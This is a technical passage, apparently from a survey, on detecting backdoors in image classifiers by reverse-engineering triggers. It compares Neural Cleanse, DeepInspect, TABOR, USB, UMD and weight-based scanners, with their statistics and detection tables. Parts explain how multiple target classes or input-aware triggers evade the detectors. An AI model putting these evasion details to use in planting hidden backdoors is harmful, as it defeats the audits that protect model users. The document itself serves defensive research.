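For the deeper VGG-16 and VGG-19, the method reached fooling rates of only 47.1% and 43.6%. It does better than the original loop when the loop is given the wrong kind of images. With photographs of places instead of ImageNet objects, the original loop's fooling rate on GoogLeNet fell to 28.2%. The method still uses some data, because Mopuri and Garg chose which version of the perturbation to keep using 1,000 held-out images. A more serious limitation for backdoor detection is that the loss does not involve any class, so the method gives no perturbation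 size to compare between classes.

In *DeepInspect*, Chen, Fu and colleagues kept the comparison between classes and made substitute images by model inversion, which starts from an arbitrary input and changes it until the network assigns it to a chosen class with high probability. Five such images per class were enough in their timing tests.

Chen and colleagues then trained a single generator, a neural network that takes random noise and a class t and outputs an additive perturbation for that class. The suspect classifier stayed fixed while the generator learned from a weighted sum of three losses. The first rewards perturbations that make the classifier output t, the second is meant to keep the altered images looking genuine, and the third penalises any perturbation whose L1 norm exceeds a chosen threshold. They set the weights so that the perturbations made the classifier output t at least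 95% of the time. For classifiers that take large images, they trained the generator to work in a compressed representation, because generating full-size perturbations was slow and unstable.

Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored models, with between 10 and 2,622 classes, and their clean counterparts. DeepInspect classified all ten correctly. On traffic-sign models with square triggers of various sizes, it found every backdoor, while Neural Cleanse missed three. This comparison favours DeepInspect, since both methods were given the substitute images and Neural Cleanse was designed for real ones. With real images, the two performed about equally. In MNIST models, DeepInspect also found backdoors with three and five target classes but missed one with seven.

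### Searching without gradients

A company may offer a classifier only as an online service, where a defender can submit images but can't see the weights. Chen and colleagues described DeepInspect as suitable for this situation, since it uses only the model's confidence scores. Guo and colleagues disputed this, because training the generator requires the model's parameters. Their objection is reasonable, since the generator's losses must be back-propagated through the classifier, which requires its weights.

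A defender who has only the model's scores can estimate the gradient by trial. The search tries many small random changes to the current pattern, records how much each one raises the score for the class under test, and averages the changes, weighting each by its effect. The average points roughly in the direction that raises the score. According to Guo and colleagues, B3D, a 2021 method by Dong and colleagues, searches for triggers with an estimate of this kind, called natural evolution strategies. This requires many queries. With 100 random changes and 40 images, a single step would take 4,000 queries, whereas back-propagation would need one pass for each image.

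Guo and colleagues went further and assumed that the defender sees only the predicted label, not the scores, and has 40 clean images per class. A small random change then usually leaves the label the same, because the label changes only near a decision boundary. This makes the mask search hard to run, since the images with a candidate trigger would all have to lie close to the boundary of the target class.

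They therefore replaced the mask with an additive perturbation μ = m·Δ. The masked and additive versions of an image differ only by m·x, which is zero wherever the mask is zero. If the trigger covers few pixels, the two versions can differ only to a limited extent in their loss. They could therefore minimise the loss of the additive version plus a penalty on the L1 norm of μ, estimating the gradient from the model's predicted labels alone.

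Guo and colleagues measured how concentrated each perturbation was rather than its total size. On a CIFAR-10 network with a 4 by 4 trigger, the perturbation for the target class was concentrated in a few pixels, while that for a clean class was spread out. The highest peak from a single image is unreliable, because 47% of the peaks for the target class fell within the range of the clean classes, so they took the largest peak over several images. If the images were independent, the chance of five peaks all falling within the clean range would be about 2%. The method classified at least 86.7% of models correctly across their tasks, comparable to two methods with full access to the weights.

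*DeBackdoor* (2025) uses simulated annealing instead of gradients. It proposes random changes to a candidate trigger and keeps those that improve it. It also accepts some changes that make the trigger worse, so that it can escape local optima where a gradient search would get stuck. It accepts fewer of these as the search goes on. The method needs little data and was designed for defenders who can only query a single model. In tests against eight attacks on five datasets, it outperformed detectors that had more access.

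### What a search costs

Wang and colleagues' search took an average of 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube Face model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes, using one Nvidia Titan X graphics card. They estimated that the full analysis would take up to 17 days for the larger face recognisers with 2,622 classes, which is more than nine minutes per class.

Wang and colleagues cut the time by stopping most searches early. The first few steps find a rough solution and the rest mainly refine it, so the ranking of the classes settles long before the masks do. They advanced all the searches together and listed the 100 classes with the smallest masks after each step. They stopped once more than 50 of those classes had stayed on the list between consecutive steps, ten steps in a row. This took 35 minutes. They then spent 44 minutes completing the search for the 100 leading classes and for 100 random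 ones, which served as a sample of normal mask sizes. The whole process took 1.3 hours, a quarter of the original time. The shortened search still flagged the true target class, and it wrongly flagged 9 other classes, compared with 23 for the full search.

For small models, searching every pair of classes is not much slower than searching every class. With ten classes and 100 images per class, the mask search uses 900 images in each of 10 searches, and the pairwise search uses 100 images in each of 90, so both process 9,000 images per round of steps. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the pairwise search was faster, at 698 seconds per model against 912, because moving images from one class takes fewer steps than moving images from nine at once. With many classes, there are too many pairs for the search to be practical. The YouTube Face model has about 1.6 million, so the searches would take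 19 days even at one second each.

The generator in Chen and colleagues' DeepInspect learns perturbations for all the classes in one training run, which saves time over Neural Cleanse only when there are many classes. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster on 10 classes and 1.2 times faster on 43, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster on 1,000 classes and 9.7 times faster on 2,622.

More recent methods save time by not searching for a trigger in the pixels. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, timed several of them against Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, which both need images. FeatureRE searches for triggers in the network's internal features. The other methods work without images. DF-TND perturbs random noise and checks how easily each class is reached. MM-BD looks for inputs that maximise a class's lead over the rest, while FreeEagle and BARBIE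 optimise artificial values fed into the later layers. Yu and colleagues' own method, DFBScanner, runs no search and instead computes statistics of the final layer's weights, such as each class's average weight, and compares them with those of clean models.

| Method | Time, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Backdoors found / false alarms | Time, TinyImageNet (200 classes) | Backdoors found / false alarms |
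|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 383 s | 53% / 18% | over 24 h | 70% / 16% |
| FeatureRE | 381 s | 27% / 14% | 14 h | 69% / 16% |
| DF-TND | 93 s | 20% / 5% | 11 h | 27% / 2% |
| FreeEagle | 75 s | 27% / 18% | 30 min | 24% / 7% |
| MM-BD | 16 s | 33% / 29% | 30 min | 34% / 16% |
| BARBIE | 177 s | 86% / 62% | 5.3 h | 92% / 68% |
| DFBScanner | 0.001 s | 88% / 2% | 0.001 s | 98% / 2% |

Neural Cleanse scored low partly because many of the backdoors in this test do not use a patch. On MNIST, where Yu and colleagues planted only patch triggers, Neural Cleanse found every backdoor without a false alarm. They measured the accuracy of the three slowest methods on TinyImageNet by searching only the suspected target class, because complete runs would have taken too long.

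DFBScanner's speed depends on preparation that a defender may be unable to do. Yu and colleagues chose its statistics and thresholds using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, and the version in the table was tuned separately for each architecture and dataset. Xiang and colleagues had rejected relying on such example models as unrealistic, and their own search uses none. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner still found 97% of the backdoors, with false alarms on 4% of the clean models. It identifies the suspected target class but doesn't recover the trigger. A defender who wants to confirm the result by stamping a pattern on clean images still has to run a search, though only for that class.

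## From perturbation sizes to a verdict

A search gives the defender a list of perturbation sizes, one for each class or each pair of classes. A backdoor should make at least one of them unusually small, but no fixed threshold works for every model, because masks tend to be larger for larger images. Most detectors therefore compare each size with the others from the same model, so the defender does not need a clean model for reference.

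### The anomaly index

The familiar way to spot an outlier is to count how many standard deviations it lies from the mean. This works poorly on short lists, because the outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues used medians instead, which a single extreme value barely affects. Their calculation has five steps:

1. Find the median of the sizes.
2. Compute each size's distance from the median.
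3. Take the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD).
4. Multiply the MAD by 1.4826.
5. Divide each class's distance from the median by the result. This gives the class's anomaly index.

The factor 1.4826 comes from the normal distribution, in which half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre. The MAD is therefore 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1/0.6745 is 1.4826. If the sizes are normally distributed, the anomaly index measures how many standard deviations a size is from the median. Wang and colleagues treat a class as a backdoor target if its index exceeds 2 and its size is below the median. They ignore unusually large sizes, which only show that a class is hard to reach.

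The code that Wang and colleagues published includes a backdoored traffic-sign model with 43 classes. For this model, the program prints a median of 64.47, a MAD of 13.24 and a mask size of 16.12 for label 33. The index is

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

The printed MAD already includes the factor 1.4826. Without it, the MAD is 8.93, so about half of the masks have sizes between 55.5 and 73.4. An index of 2 corresponds to a size of 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38. Only label 33 is below this limit, and it is far below.

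### What Neural Cleanse detected

In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, all six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts had one below 2. The method also worked when they replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels in four of the models, and when they used triangles and chessboard shapes on traffic signs.

In four of the six models, the true target was the only class with an index above 2. In the YouTube Face model, the 23 labels that the full search wrongly flagged also scored above 2, as did one uninfected label in a borrowed face recogniser. Wang and colleagues did not consider this a problem, because these labels are easier to reach than most, and retraining the model to resist the patterns found for them lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. But a defender who wants to know the attacker's target still has 24 candidates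 in the YouTube Face model, even though the true one has the smallest mask.

About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of the mean, so an ordinary value falls outside that range only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues use this figure when they write that a value with an index above 2 has a probability of more than 95% of being an outlier, but it doesn't measure how likely a model is to contain a backdoor. About 2.3% of ordinary values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so a model with 1,283 classes should have about 29 such values by chance, close to the 23 that Wang and colleagues found.

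Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, a method for backdoors with any number of targets, raise the threshold as the number of values grows. If N ordinary values come independently from a normal distribution, the most extreme one on the suspicious side exceeds θ with probability β when

θ = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share q of the normal distribution lies. With one size per class and β = 0.05, the formula gives these thresholds:

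| Classes | Chance of at least one false flag with threshold 2 | Threshold for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 3.04 |
| 1,283 | almost 100% | 3.94 |

The sample traffic-sign model would still count as backdoored, with an index of 3.65 against a threshold of 3.04. The YouTube Face model would narrowly pass as clean, because its index was 3.91.

The perturbation sizes for the clean YouTube Face model do not follow a normal distribution. If they did, about 29 of its 1,283 labels would have reached an index of 2 by chance, but none did. The shape of the distribution evidently varies between models, so the threshold of 2 is based on experience with a few models and does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms.

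### A test on every pair of classes

With one size per class, a ten-class model that has one target provides only nine ordinary sizes to show what is normal. Xiang and colleagues argued that this may be too few for a reliable verdict. Their pairwise search returns K(K − 1) sizes for K classes, or 90 for ten classes. They take the reciprocal of each size, which turns the smallest perturbation into the largest value, r_max. They then compute how often a clean model would produce a value at least that large:

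1. Set aside the K − 1 largest reciprocals. At most K − 1 pairs lead into a single target class, so the other (K − 1)² values should be ordinary. For ten classes, this sets aside 9 values and keeps 81.
2. Fit a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive values with a long tail on the right, to the values kept. This is the null distribution, meaning the distribution expected without a backdoor.
3. Compute p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1)), where G(r) is the share of the null distribution below r.
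4. If p is below 0.05, conclude that the model has a backdoor and name the pair with the largest reciprocal as its source and target.

Step 3 uses an exponent because r_max is the largest of many values. Ten classes give 90 values, so if one ordinary value in 1,000 would exceed r_max, p is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or about 0.086, and the model passes. If only one in 10,000 would exceed it, p is about 0.009 and the model fails. Statisticians call this an order-statistic p-value because it concerns a value's rank in a sorted list. The formula treats the 90 values as independent, although perturbations into the same class may well have similar sizes. Such dependence would make p too large, so the test would miss some backdoors but raise fewer false alarms.

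In a clean model, the nine values set aside in step 2 are ordinary too, so a curve fitted to the other 81 as if they were the whole list would have too short a tail, and r_max would look suspicious. Xiang and colleagues instead treat the 81 values as a sample cut off at the smallest of the nine, and work out the full curve from that. Fitting the curve to all 90 values lets the backdoor's own values stretch the tail, which makes r_max look less suspicious. The detection rate fell to about half when they tried this.

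### Correcting for classes that are naturally confused

Some pairs of classes need only a small perturbation because the classifier already confuses them. Suppose it labels 8% of unmodified cat images as dogs, and a perturbation of size 0.9 raises the share to 80%. The perturbation had to change the classifier's label for only 72% of the images, so its size is misleadingly small.

Xiang and colleagues correct for this by fitting a curve to the perturbation's size and the share of images moved at each step of the search, then extending it back to where the share would be zero. If the points for the cat images lay on a straight line, the share would rise by 0.8 per unit of size and reach zero at −0.1. The corrected size would then be 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. In practice they fitted a cubic polynomial, and other orders from two to five gave similar results.

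They tested their method and Neural Cleanse on four groups of 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers. The triggers were either four slightly altered pixels or a chessboard pattern too faint to see. Each method used 100 clean images per class. The last column gives the share of clean classifiers correctly identified as clean.

| Method | Four pixels, one source class | Chessboard, one source class | Chessboard, nine source classes | Clean |
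|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise test, L2 norm | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| The same with the confusion correction | 96% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Pairwise test, L1 norm | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Pairwise test, curve fitted to all 90 values | 48% | 44% | 52% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse, L1 norm | 36% | 16% | 100% | 84% |
| Neural Cleanse, L2 norm | 56% | 64% | 100% | 72% |

Neural Cleanse found every backdoor that worked on all nine other classes, the kind it was designed for. It did badly when the attacker had poisoned images from only one class. Lowering its threshold would not have helped with the chessboard trigger, because its indices for clean and backdoored models overlapped. The pairwise test had to meet a stricter standard, since its detections counted only if they named a correct source class as well as the target. If naming the target is enough, the pairwise test found all the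 chessboard backdoors.

The threshold of 0.05 should produce false alarms on about one of 25 clean models, but it produced none. At 0.2, where five false alarms were expected, the versions of the test raised between zero and two. Xiang and colleagues explain that the reciprocals of clean models had fewer values in the tail than the fitted Gamma curve. A stricter threshold of 0.01 lowered detection of the four-pixel trigger from 92% to 84% without the correction, but left it at 96% with the correction.

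The correction therefore helped find backdoors in these models, probably because confused pairs no longer lengthened the tail of the null distribution. The experiment could not show whether the correction prevents false alarms, since the uncorrected test had none. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that two classes can also be very similar without the classifier confusing them, in which case there is no confusion to correct for.

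Other detectors use variants of this test. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the defender leaves out the pairs leading into one class, fits the null distribution to the rest, and computes a p-value for the largest of the values left out. Repeating this for every class gives K p-values, and the verdict depends on whether the smallest is too low to be a plausible minimum of K random p-values. If the smallest of ten is 0.004, the final p-value is 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 0.039. *L-RED* (2020) uses one size per class and fits the Gamma curve to all the reciprocals except the largest. This is simpler, but for ten classes it leaves only nine values to fit.

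The same idea works on quantities other than sizes. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a winning entry in a backdoor-detection contest. The entry finds the highest confidence the model can be made to give each class, leaves out the largest, and fits an exponential distribution to the others. A model fails if the largest value's p-value under that distribution is below 0.08. The contestants tried every distribution in a standard software library and kept the one that best separated clean from backdoored models, so their p-value is better understood as a tuned score than as a false-alarm rate.

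### When the sizes are not normally distributed

The anomaly index measures distance the same way above and below the median, but sizes cannot fall below zero, which limits the index of a small mask. In the sample traffic-sign model, even a mask of size zero would have an index of only 64.47 / 13.24, or 4.87. If the scaled MAD is more than half the median, no small mask can reach an index of 2, and the test cannot find any backdoor.

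Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sizes are not symmetrically distributed, but cite later statistical work showing that the MAD also works on asymmetric data. It still measures spread there, but the factor 1.4826 no longer converts it into a standard deviation. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), a study of battery data, found that the usual factor can cause many false alarms when the data are not normally distributed. In an exponential distribution, for example, about 12% of values have an index above 2 on the high side, compared with 2.3% in a normal distribution, and none can reach 2 on the low side.

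Taking reciprocals turns small perturbations into large values that can stand out as outliers, but it can also produce a long tail in clean models. When Xiang, Xiong and Li applied a MAD test directly to every pair of classes, with a target false alarm rate of 5%, it flagged all ten of their clean CIFAR-10 models. They attribute this to pairs that need only a small perturbation even without an attack. In their experiments on traffic signs, where 43 classes make 1,806 pairs, the earlier pairwise test with the Gamma curve also wrongly flagged 80% of the clean models.

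DFBScanner, a weight-based detector by Yu and colleagues, combines several measures of how far a class stands out. One divides the class's distance from the mean by the full range of values, which can reveal asymmetry. Another uses bounds based on the middle half of the values. Combining these measures and tuning on example models avoids relying on a single assumed distribution.

### Several target classes can hide one another

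A second backdoor makes the first harder to detect, because it adds another small value to the list that defines what is normal. Suppose a ten-class model has one target with a mask of size 15, while the other masks have sizes 60, 65, 70 and so on up to 100. If the attacker also targets the class at 80, and then the one at 70, their masks shrink to 15 as well:

| Target classes | Median size | Scaled MAD | Anomaly index of each target |
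|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5 | 18.5 | 3.37 |
| 2 | 72.5 | 22.2 | 2.59 |
| 3 | 70 | 33.4 | 1.65 |

With three targets, the model passes as clean, although each target's mask is still only a quarter the size of the smallest ordinary mask. The backdoors go undetected because the MAD has nearly doubled, while the median has changed little.

Wang and colleagues measured how many target classes their method could detect when each had its own trigger. The limit was 3 of 10 classes for MNIST, 8 of 43 for traffic signs, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. When the traffic-sign model had more than 8 targets, the search still recovered a working trigger for each one, and every target had a smaller mask than any uninfected class. A person reading the sorted mask sizes could therefore notice a cluster of small masks that the index misses.

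The order-statistic test has a similar weakness. It sets aside enough values for one target class, so with more targets, some of the backdoor's values end up in the null distribution. Xiang, Xiong and Li tested both methods on CIFAR-10 models in which a single trigger sent each source class to a different target. Their own method, UMD, first picks out a group of pairs whose perturbations also work on one another. It then computes the MAD from the remaining pairs and compares the group's median reciprocal with theirs. The table shows how often each method gave the correct verdict on a model:

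| Method | Clean | One target | Two targets | Five targets | Eight targets | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 60% | 55% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Pairwise order-statistic test | 70% | 55% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 45% |
| UMD | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 95% |

Both older methods did much worse on clean models and single targets than in their developers' own tests. The triggers here were a large faint X and small patches of random colour, and the searches used only 10 or 20 images per class. Some of the errors may therefore come from the search rather than the test applied to its results.

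### Too few classes to know what is normal

With only two classes, the anomaly index cannot single out either one. The median lies halfway between the two perturbation sizes, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, for both classes, whatever the perturbation sizes.

With three classes, the result depends on whether the two larger sizes happen to be close together. Sizes of 70, 80 and 81 give the class with the smallest perturbation an index of 6.7, while sizes of 15, 80 and 150 give it only 0.67, even though the class with size 15 is far easier to reach than the others.

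Testing pairs of classes helps only if there are enough pairs. A two-class model has two, so after setting one aside, the defender would have to fit a two-parameter Gamma curve to a single value. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) notes that two-class models are common, for instance in diagnosing a disease or sorting reviews into positive and negative.

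A backdoor's mask can also stand out less when the model has fewer classes. Wang and colleagues could detect square triggers covering up to 39% of the image in YouTube Face models, but only up to 18% in MNIST models. They explain that with more classes, reaching an uninfected class takes a larger mask, so the backdoor's mask can be larger and still stand out.

In a two-class model, perturbation sizes can still differ clearly between a target class and an ordinary one. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis trained clean and backdoored models for 145 two-class tasks from six image datasets. Within each dataset, a suitable cut-off generally separated the sizes for target classes from the rest, but no single cut-off worked for all six datasets. For example, masks were larger for the 96 by 96 pixel images of STL-10 than for the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10. Finding the right cut-off would require example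 models for the same task, so they replaced size with a measure whose threshold is one half for every task. A defender can then judge each class on its own.

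## Starting the trigger search from a universal perturbation

Tests based on perturbation size work only if the search finds a perturbation close to the smallest one, and a gradient search that starts in the wrong place can miss a backdoor's shortcut. Neural Cleanse starts from a random mask and pattern. Xu and colleagues' method, Universal Soldier for Backdoor detection (USB), instead starts by computing a targeted universal perturbation for each class, which it then turns into a mask and a pattern. They expected this to help because a universal perturbation computed on a backdoored model tends to follow the shortcut to the target class.

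### From a universal perturbation to a mask

USB needs about 300 clean images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The perturbation stage follows the loop of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, except that each step moves an image towards the class under test rather than the nearest boundary. It produces one additive pattern *v* for each class.

The refinement stage splits *v* into a mask *m* and a pattern Δ, as in Neural Cleanse, and adjusts both. The split changes the perturbation slightly, because the mask changes a pixel less when its colour is already close to the pattern's. The refinement therefore starts only near the universal perturbation.

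For each class *t*, the refinement minimises

CE(f(x′), t) − SSIM(x, x′) + ‖m‖₁

where x is a clean image and x′ is the same image with the mask and pattern applied. CE is the cross-entropy, the loss that Neural Cleanse also uses, which is low when the network gives *t* a high probability. The last term is the L1 norm of the mask. The new term is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look. It compares small blocks of the two images and averages the results. For one block,

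SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightnesses of the block in the two images, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values up to 255. The score is 1 when the two blocks are identical.

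The table applies this formula to a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into 64 blocks of 4 by 4. Each block has an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Change to the image | SSIM of a changed block | Average over the image |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 10 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Add random noise with a standard deviation of 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Overwrite one block with a white square | 0.09 | 0.986 |

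The haze and the noise have about the same L2 norm, but the noise reduces similarity over twenty times as much because it disturbs the pattern of light and dark within each block. SSIM therefore penalizes noise spread over the whole image but penalizes a small patch or haze only slightly. The mask norm discourages haze, as in Neural Cleanse.

If the three terms have equal weight, SSIM has little influence. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.986 lowers the loss by only about 0.09, while the mask norm can be as large as 1,024. The mask norm is then the main term that keeps the trigger small, as in Neural Cleanse.

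### Why the starting point should matter

Starting the search from a universal perturbation can help in cases like the earlier example with two corner pixels, where the network predicts A when *a* + 20τ₁τ₂ > 0. A search that penalised size missed that trigger when both pixels started at 0.01.

The original universal loop is built from DeepFool steps, which have no size penalty. For the B image that is hardest to move, with *a* = −6 and both pixels at 0.01, the score is −5.998 and its gradient with respect to *a*, τ₁ and τ₂ is (1, 0.2, 0.2). The step to the estimated boundary is 5.998/1.08, or about 5.55, times this gradient. It raises *a* by 5.55 and each pixel by 1.11, which clipping limits to the maximum brightness of 1. The result has an L1 size of about 7.5, larger than necessary, but it includes the trigger. A refinement that penalises size can then undo the change to *a*, since the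 two fully bright pixels alone give a score of −6 + 20 = 14. It can also dim the pixels to about 0.55, the lowest brightness that keeps the score positive, leaving a perturbation of size 1.1.

This fails if both pixels are completely black, because the gradient is then (1, 0, 0) and the step changes only *a*. The universal loop starts from *v* = 0, so it can find a trigger of this kind only if the clean images already contain a trace of it.

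A universal perturbation can also lead the search away from the backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes cases where Neural Cleanse gets stuck in a local minimum and misses patch triggers, which it was designed to find. The paper links this failure to universal perturbations, because the search for them optimises the same loss. In a CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger that looked like an actual aeroplane and made the model predict "aeroplane". Such a pattern can produce the target class almost every time, even if nobody poisoned that class. USB may start from one of these natural patterns and stay close to it during refinement. The method depends on the backdoor's shortcut being so much easier to follow that the perturbation stage finds it first. How often that happens has to be tested by experiment.

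### TABOR, the other baseline

Xu and colleagues compared USB with Neural Cleanse and TABOR. TABOR keeps the mask search but adds penalties to steer it away from misleading solutions. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed these penalties by running the basic mask search on one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier and studying the patterns it returned. Some patterns were very large or scattered over the image. Others had a plausible size but covered the sign itself. Sometimes the search returned a pattern that included the real trigger but was larger than it.

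They added four terms to the loss:

- A size penalty applies to the mask and to any colour in the pattern outside the masked area.
- A smoothness penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. A solid 4 by 4 square away from the edge scores 16, and sixteen isolated pixels score 64.
- A blocking penalty is high if the network can no longer recognise the image after the search blanks out the masked area. This rules out patterns that cover the sign.
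- An explanation penalty is high if the trigger alone, without the image, fails to produce the target class. This removes parts of the pattern that contribute nothing.

TABOR also looks for outliers in a quality score, where Neural Cleanse uses the mask norm. The score combines the pattern's size and smoothness with the success rates of three checks: stamping the pattern on clean images, removing it, and giving the network only the important features. Both methods identify outliers with the median absolute deviation.

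The blocking penalty reflects Guo and colleagues' assumption that an attacker's trigger is a geometric shape or common symbol in a corner of the image. They excluded irregular triggers such as watermarks. They also assumed that the defender sees only the model's output probabilities, but their search uses gradient descent, which needs either the weights or many queries to estimate the gradient.

They reported that Neural Cleanse failed almost completely when they varied a trigger's size, shape and position, and that TABOR did much better. Xu and colleagues did not find such a difference. Neural Cleanse detected 93% of the backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, and TABOR detected 92%.

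### What USB detected

USB detected 98% of those same models, only five percentage points more than Neural Cleanse, because the older method already found most of the backdoors. In one ResNet-18 example, the perturbation for the backdoored class had a size of 4.49, while the average for the other classes was about twelve times as large, at 53.76. A gap that wide is easy to detect with the outlier test.

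The difference was much larger for input-aware triggers. In this attack, a generator network produces a different trigger for each image, and the attacker trains the model so that one image's trigger should not work on another. USB detected all 15 models with such backdoors, while Neural Cleanse and TABOR detected none.

This success does not follow from the shortcut argument, which assumes one trigger that moves every image into the target class. No single input-aware trigger does that, so a small universal perturbation need not exist. USB evidently found one anyway, which suggests that the poisoned training made the target class easier to reach for all images, including through patterns the attacker never used. A pattern that USB recovers from such a model cannot be the attacker's trigger, because the attacker has a different one for every image. USB succeeded in all 15 attempts, but with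 so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate extends down to 78%.

Some of these researchers later retested the two baselines in *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a different detector. They used three architectures on CIFAR-10, with 20 models for each combination of architecture and attack. Neural Cleanse and TABOR each found 56 of the 60 patch backdoors, again 93%, and none of the 60 input-aware ones. This confirms that the baselines have a weakness, but the comparison did not include USB.

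USB did worse on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. It flagged 3 of 15 clean models and missed 5 of 30 backdoored ones. At those rates, a defender who checked 100 traffic-sign models, 10 of them backdoored, would get about 8 correct detections and 18 false alarms. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, though, because with only 15 clean models its 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 48%. USB may have done worse on GTSRB partly because chance outliers are more likely among 43 classes than among ten.

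Xu and colleagues conclude that USB detected 157 of 160 backdoored models, but the tables in the main text of their paper add up to 171 of 175. The smaller count leaves out 15 models with Latent Backdoor, 14 of which USB detected. In this attack, the backdoor is planted in a general model and becomes active once a user adapts that model to a new task. The detection rate is about 98% with either count. Both counts leave out the traffic-sign models, which bring the total to 196 of 205, or 96%.

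These totals cover only backdoored models, so they don't measure false alarms. A detector that flagged every model would find every backdoor. Ruling this out requires testing clean models, but Xu and colleagues tested none on ImageNet, so USB's false-alarm rate on larger photographs is unknown.

### Running time and reuse

In one test, Xu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse took 1,154 seconds for a single class, which would come to 3.2 hours for a model with ten classes. Wang and colleagues' search of their YouTube Face model had taken about one eightieth as long per class. Running times depend on the network, image size, number of steps and hardware, so they can be used to compare methods only within one experiment.

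USB runs two searches for each class where Neural Cleanse runs one. It can save time only if a good starting point shortens the refinement by more than the perturbation stage takes, or if the defender can skip that stage for some models. Xu and colleagues argue that the defender can skip it by computing a universal perturbation once and reusing it on similar models. For 100 models with ten classes each, this would reduce the number of perturbations from 1,000 to 10.

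They cite earlier research on universal perturbations to support this claim and did not measure it themselves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found transfer between clean networks and counted any wrong label as a success. A backdoor detector needs a perturbation that leads to one particular class, and it must find a shortcut that may exist in only one of the models.

In the worked example, a perturbation computed on a clean classifier raises *a*, the feature that separates the two classes. It would also work on a backdoored classifier for the same task, because both use *a*. But it doesn't contain the trigger, since the clean classifier ignores the corner pixels. A perturbation computed on a backdoored classifier would contain that model's trigger, but this wouldn't help find a different trigger in another model. So mostly the features that normally separate the classes transfer between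 models, and starting from them could lead the refinement into the local minimum that USB is meant to avoid.

Testing the claim for USB would require analysing the same suspect models twice, once with reused perturbations and once with new ones, and comparing the detection rates.

### Other detectors that use universal perturbations

Backdoor detectors that used universal perturbations, including the one in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020), existed before the first version of *Universal Soldier* presented USB as the first. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) also used a universal perturbation, but to decide whether a particular image contains a trigger rather than whether a model contains a backdoor.

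That method computes a universal perturbation from 300 clean images and adds it to each incoming image. The perturbation usually changes a clean image's label, but an image with a trigger usually keeps the target label because the trigger outweighs the perturbation. In the first worked example, with the score *a* + 20*τ*, a B image with *a* = −6 and the full trigger has a score of 14. Lowering *a* by 6 reduces the score to 8, which is still well inside A. The method treats any image whose label stays the same as carrying a trigger, so with a fooling rate of 90%, it wrongly flags the other 10% of clean images.

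*Detection of backdoor attacks using targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also uses perturbations aimed at a chosen class to detect backdoors in deep networks.

Larger comparisons of detectors have tended to omit USB. The main benchmark of Yu and colleagues tests seven existing detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models across twelve architectures, but it does not include USB. *BAN* cites USB without testing it. The results described here therefore come from USB's developers, who trained the models themselves.

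Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), three of whom also developed USB, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses in *SoK*. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. Most papers used simple, visible patches as triggers, and very few considered an attacker who knows the defense. The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments on a selection of these defenses and found that effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, architecture and attack. USB's own ImageNet tests used only ten classes, so it is unclear how well its starting point works when the search must cover hundreds of classes.

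## Signals other than raw size

Comparing perturbation sizes across classes works poorly when a model has only two classes or many target classes. In a backdoored model, the perturbation that changes the model's predictions on all images also tends to resemble those that change its prediction on a single image, and a perturbation made for one image often works on others.

### Similarity to per-image perturbations

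In the earlier example of 100 images whose shortest paths to the boundary were perpendicular, the universal perturbation had length 10 and pointed almost at right angles to every single path. Cosine similarity measures this:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

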